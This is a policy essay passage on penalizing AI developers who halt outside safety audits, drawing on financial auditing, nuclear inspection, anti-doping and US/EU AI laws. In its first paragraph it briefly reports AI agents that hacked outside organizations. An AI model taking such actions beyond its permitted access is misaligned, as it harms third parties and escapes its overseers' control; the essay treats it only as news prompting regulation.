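Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The same article reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Requesting information is a milder step than demanding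 access to a model, so these cases don't yet show what the Office would do if a developer refused to give its evaluators access.

### No conclusion and no approval

Auditors issue an adverse opinion when they conclude that a company's accounts are misleading, and a disclaimer of opinion when they can't form a view. International Standard on Auditing 705 calls for a disclaimer when the auditor can't get enough evidence and any undetected errors could be both material and pervasive. If management is withholding the evidence, the auditor must first ask it to stop and then take the matter to the people who oversee management. If that fails and the missing evidence is serious enough, the auditor has to resign or issue a disclaimer.

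Auditors can accurately report that they couldn't verify accounts both when the records are poor and when the money doesn't exist, so a disclaimer alone doesn't distinguish the two. Auditors issued a disclaimer for the US Department of Defense every year from 2018 to 2024, mainly because its records and accounting systems were poor. In June 2020, the accounting firm EY refused to sign the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, because it couldn't confirm the existence of €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts. Wirecard soon admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

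A finding of "unable to verify" puts pressure on an organization only if the organization needs approval. US securities rules require listed companies to file accounts with an auditor's opinion, and a disclaimer does not meet this requirement. Congress, by contrast, continued to fund the Department of Defense after auditors issued disclaimers on the department's accounts.

Nuclear inspection uses almost the same wording. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board doesn't have to prove that any material is missing, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

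The Board used this power against North Korea in 1993. The agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Inspectors asked to visit two more sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and North Korea refused. On April 1, the Board found that it couldn't rule out diversion and that North Korea had violated its agreement, and reported both findings to the Security Council. The refusal was more alarming because the samples had already contradicted the country's declaration.

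### Exclusion after repeated refusal

The US Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 covers companies listed on American stock exchanges whose auditors the US audit regulator can't inspect because a foreign government won't allow it. The act originally banned trading in a company's shares after three consecutive years without inspection, regardless of the quality of its accounts. Congress cut the period to two years in December 2022.

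After years of negotiation had failed to secure access, the regulator determined in December 2021 that it couldn't fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put more than 150 companies at risk of exclusion. That threat led the two governments to reach an agreement in August 2022. Inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and the regulator withdrew its determination in December.

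The first inspections covered eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in the auditors' work in seven. These deficiencies didn't show that the companies' accounts were false, but they do suggest that the files previously closed to inspectors had contained problems worth finding.

The act is awkward to copy because it would have penalized companies and their shareholders for the Chinese government's refusal to allow inspections. A developer could be in the same position if its government or cloud provider blocked an audit. Excluding the developer can still be reasonable, because buyers lack the information whoever is to blame, but it would be unfair to call this a punishment.

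### American laws and bills on frontier AI

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require an outside evaluation or set a consequence for stopping one early. However, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it could be liable if it halted an outside evaluation that its framework promised. New York's RAISE Act, also signed in 2025, similarly relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

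Under SB 53, a developer that redacts trade secrets or security details from a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Federal bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would go further. A draft called the Great American AI Act would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, draws on that draft and also proposes audits (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The sponsors' summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), includes independent audits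 and incident reports but mentions no consequence for an unfinished audit.

Two Senate proposals focus on enforcement. Mills reports that a bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If refusing to finish an audit counted as a violation, a developer fined at the maximum rate would owe the $50 million used in the earlier examples after 200 days. A daily penalty suits a refusal better than a single fine because the developer can stop the penalty from growing by completing the test.

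The other proposal, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would let the government stop a release. Its effect on halted audits would depend on who has the burden of proof. If the government must prove that a model is unsafe, a developer can protect its release by halting the test that would have supplied the proof. This does not work if the developer must prove that the model is safe, because a halt leaves it without permission to release the model.

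### Which rule fits which halt

A regulator could use different rules for the four points at which a developer can stop:

| When the developer stops | Public record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before committing to a model | "Not evaluated" | No approval, and a fine if the law requires the evaluation |
| After committing, before any result exists | "Unable to verify" | Time to resume, no approval meanwhile, and a fine if the developer has no good reason |
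| When only the developer has the verdict | "Presumed to have failed" | The same as for a failure, unless the developer finishes |
| When the evaluator has the verdict but the public doesn't | The actual verdict | A fine for trying to suppress it |

Recording every unfinished audit as a "fail" would be simpler. It also seems fair to make the developer bear the risk of an unfinished run, because the developer can usually finish it and knows better than anyone why it didn't. The regulator wouldn't have to prove a motive, and a developer that had already seen a "fail" result would gain nothing by halting.

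The main argument against recording a halt as a "fail" is that a "fail" is a claim about the model, and for early halts that claim would often be false. A hostile evaluator could also break the run to force a "fail".

Anti-doping rules suggest a way around this dispute, because they penalize a refused test like a positive one without declaring it positive. A regulator could deny approval to an unaudited model as if it had failed, but state in the public record only that nobody could verify it. This removes most of the benefit of halting and requires no guess about the result. It also goes further than the "no certificate, no claim" rule, which stops a developer from advertising a pass but not from selling the model.

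A presumption of failure is still useful when a decision depends on the model's actual safety, such as whether to warn users of a model already on sale. It should apply only if the developer could have read the verdict and the evaluator couldn't. Even then, the regulator should first offer the developer a chance to finish the audit. In the earlier example, developers halted the audits of 120 failing and 40 passing models after reading the verdict. Suppose each developer gets a week to release the verdict, and 36 of those with passing models and 20 of those with failing models do so. Of the 104 audits still unfinished, 100 are of failing models, which raises the share of failures from 75% before the offer to 96%.

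### Secrets and dangerous tests

Developers will often cite trade secrets, and the objection can be a good one before a run starts. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to see inside models, because tests that only send prompts and read replies can miss hidden risks. They acknowledge that this access increases the danger of theft and recommend combining enclaves, on-site tests and confidentiality agreements. A developer that withholds its weights but offers an encrypted test responds better than one that refuses everything, though the offer would not be enough if the evaluator needed to examine the model's internal workings.

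In enforcement proceedings, the EU regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim of secrecy separately, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. An audit agreement could sensibly demand the same detail from a developer that stops a run to protect a secret.

Trade secrets are a weak reason to halt an audit when only the verdict is left, because "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing about how a model works and the developer agreed to release it. The exception is when the developer has evidence that the evaluator has been using the protocol to extract its secrets, for example through selective failure. It should then be able to stop, but should also have to give that evidence to the regulator.

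Dangerous test content is a separate difficulty because a developer may reasonably not want its model to write instructions for making nerve agents, yet it can't inspect the prompts in advance in an encrypted audit. Someone else has to inspect them, perhaps a government body with experience of such material. The EU regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's information security before the appointment, and private audits should include the same check. After these checks, the developer can still object to publishing the model's replies, but their danger is no reason to withhold a one-word verdict.

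### Evaluators who overreach and machines that fail

A developer may have good reason to refuse an evaluator that demands far more access than its test needs or works for a competitor. O'Connor's reasoning in the blood-test case suggests that a refusal should count against a developer only if the request was lawful and the test was safe and routine. Few AI evaluations are routine yet, so regulators should approve the test and the evaluator before they penalize a refusal.

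The EU's regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an independent expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert, but the regulation doesn't pause the deadline for access while the Commission considers the objection, so a developer that waits for an answer risks a fine. Sealing the verdict until the dispute ends would protect both sides better.

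Technical faults justify allowing more time, at least at first. Under the EU regulation, the Commission treats a file as not received if it can't use the file or verify its signature, but it must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The same rule would suit a corrupted message in an audit. The regulation's rule on extensions is less suitable, because a developer has to ask before the deadline expires, and a server that crashes ten minutes beforehand may leave no time to ask. An audit agreement could instead accept a request within a day of the crash.

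Regulators should be less patient with repeated faults. If each honest run has an independent 5% chance of crashing, the chance of three crashes in a row is 1 in 8,000. After three unfinished audits in a row, a regulator could therefore exclude the developer from government contracts, for example, without having to prove why any of the audits stopped. It should first check that one persistent fault didn't cause all three, and it should lift the exclusion as soon as the developer completes an audit.

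### Developers who never enter

The most serious objection to strict rules is that they may drive developers away. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, weeks after inspectors demanded access to the two sites. It suspended the withdrawal that June, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In August 2022, when Chinese companies faced the threat of exclusion, five large state-owned ones announced they would voluntarily leave the New York Stock Exchange. Avoiding punishment was probably not the only motive in either case, but both show that an inspection regime can lose the parties inspectors most want to examine.

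The same pressure applies to audits. Suppose a developer has an even chance of passing, a pass is worth $30 million and a public failure costs $50 million. If the developer can halt after reading "fail", and customers then infer a 75% chance of failure, halting costs $37.5 million, so the developer loses an average of $3.75 million by entering the audit. If every halt counts as a failure, the average loss rises to $10 million. Under this stricter rule, the developer will take part only if staying out costs more than $10 million.

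Drivers and athletes can avoid testing only by giving up something they want. South Dakota treats anyone who drives on its roads as having consented to a blood-alcohol test, and athletes accept drug testing when they enter a competition. A developer that can sell its model without an audit gives up very little by declining one, so heavy penalties for halting a voluntary audit would mostly deter developers from starting. For voluntary audits, a regulator can probably impose no more than a public record of the halt and the loss of any certificate. If the law makes an audit a condition of sale, regulators can punish halts severely, provided that the developer can't escape the penalty by refusing to start.
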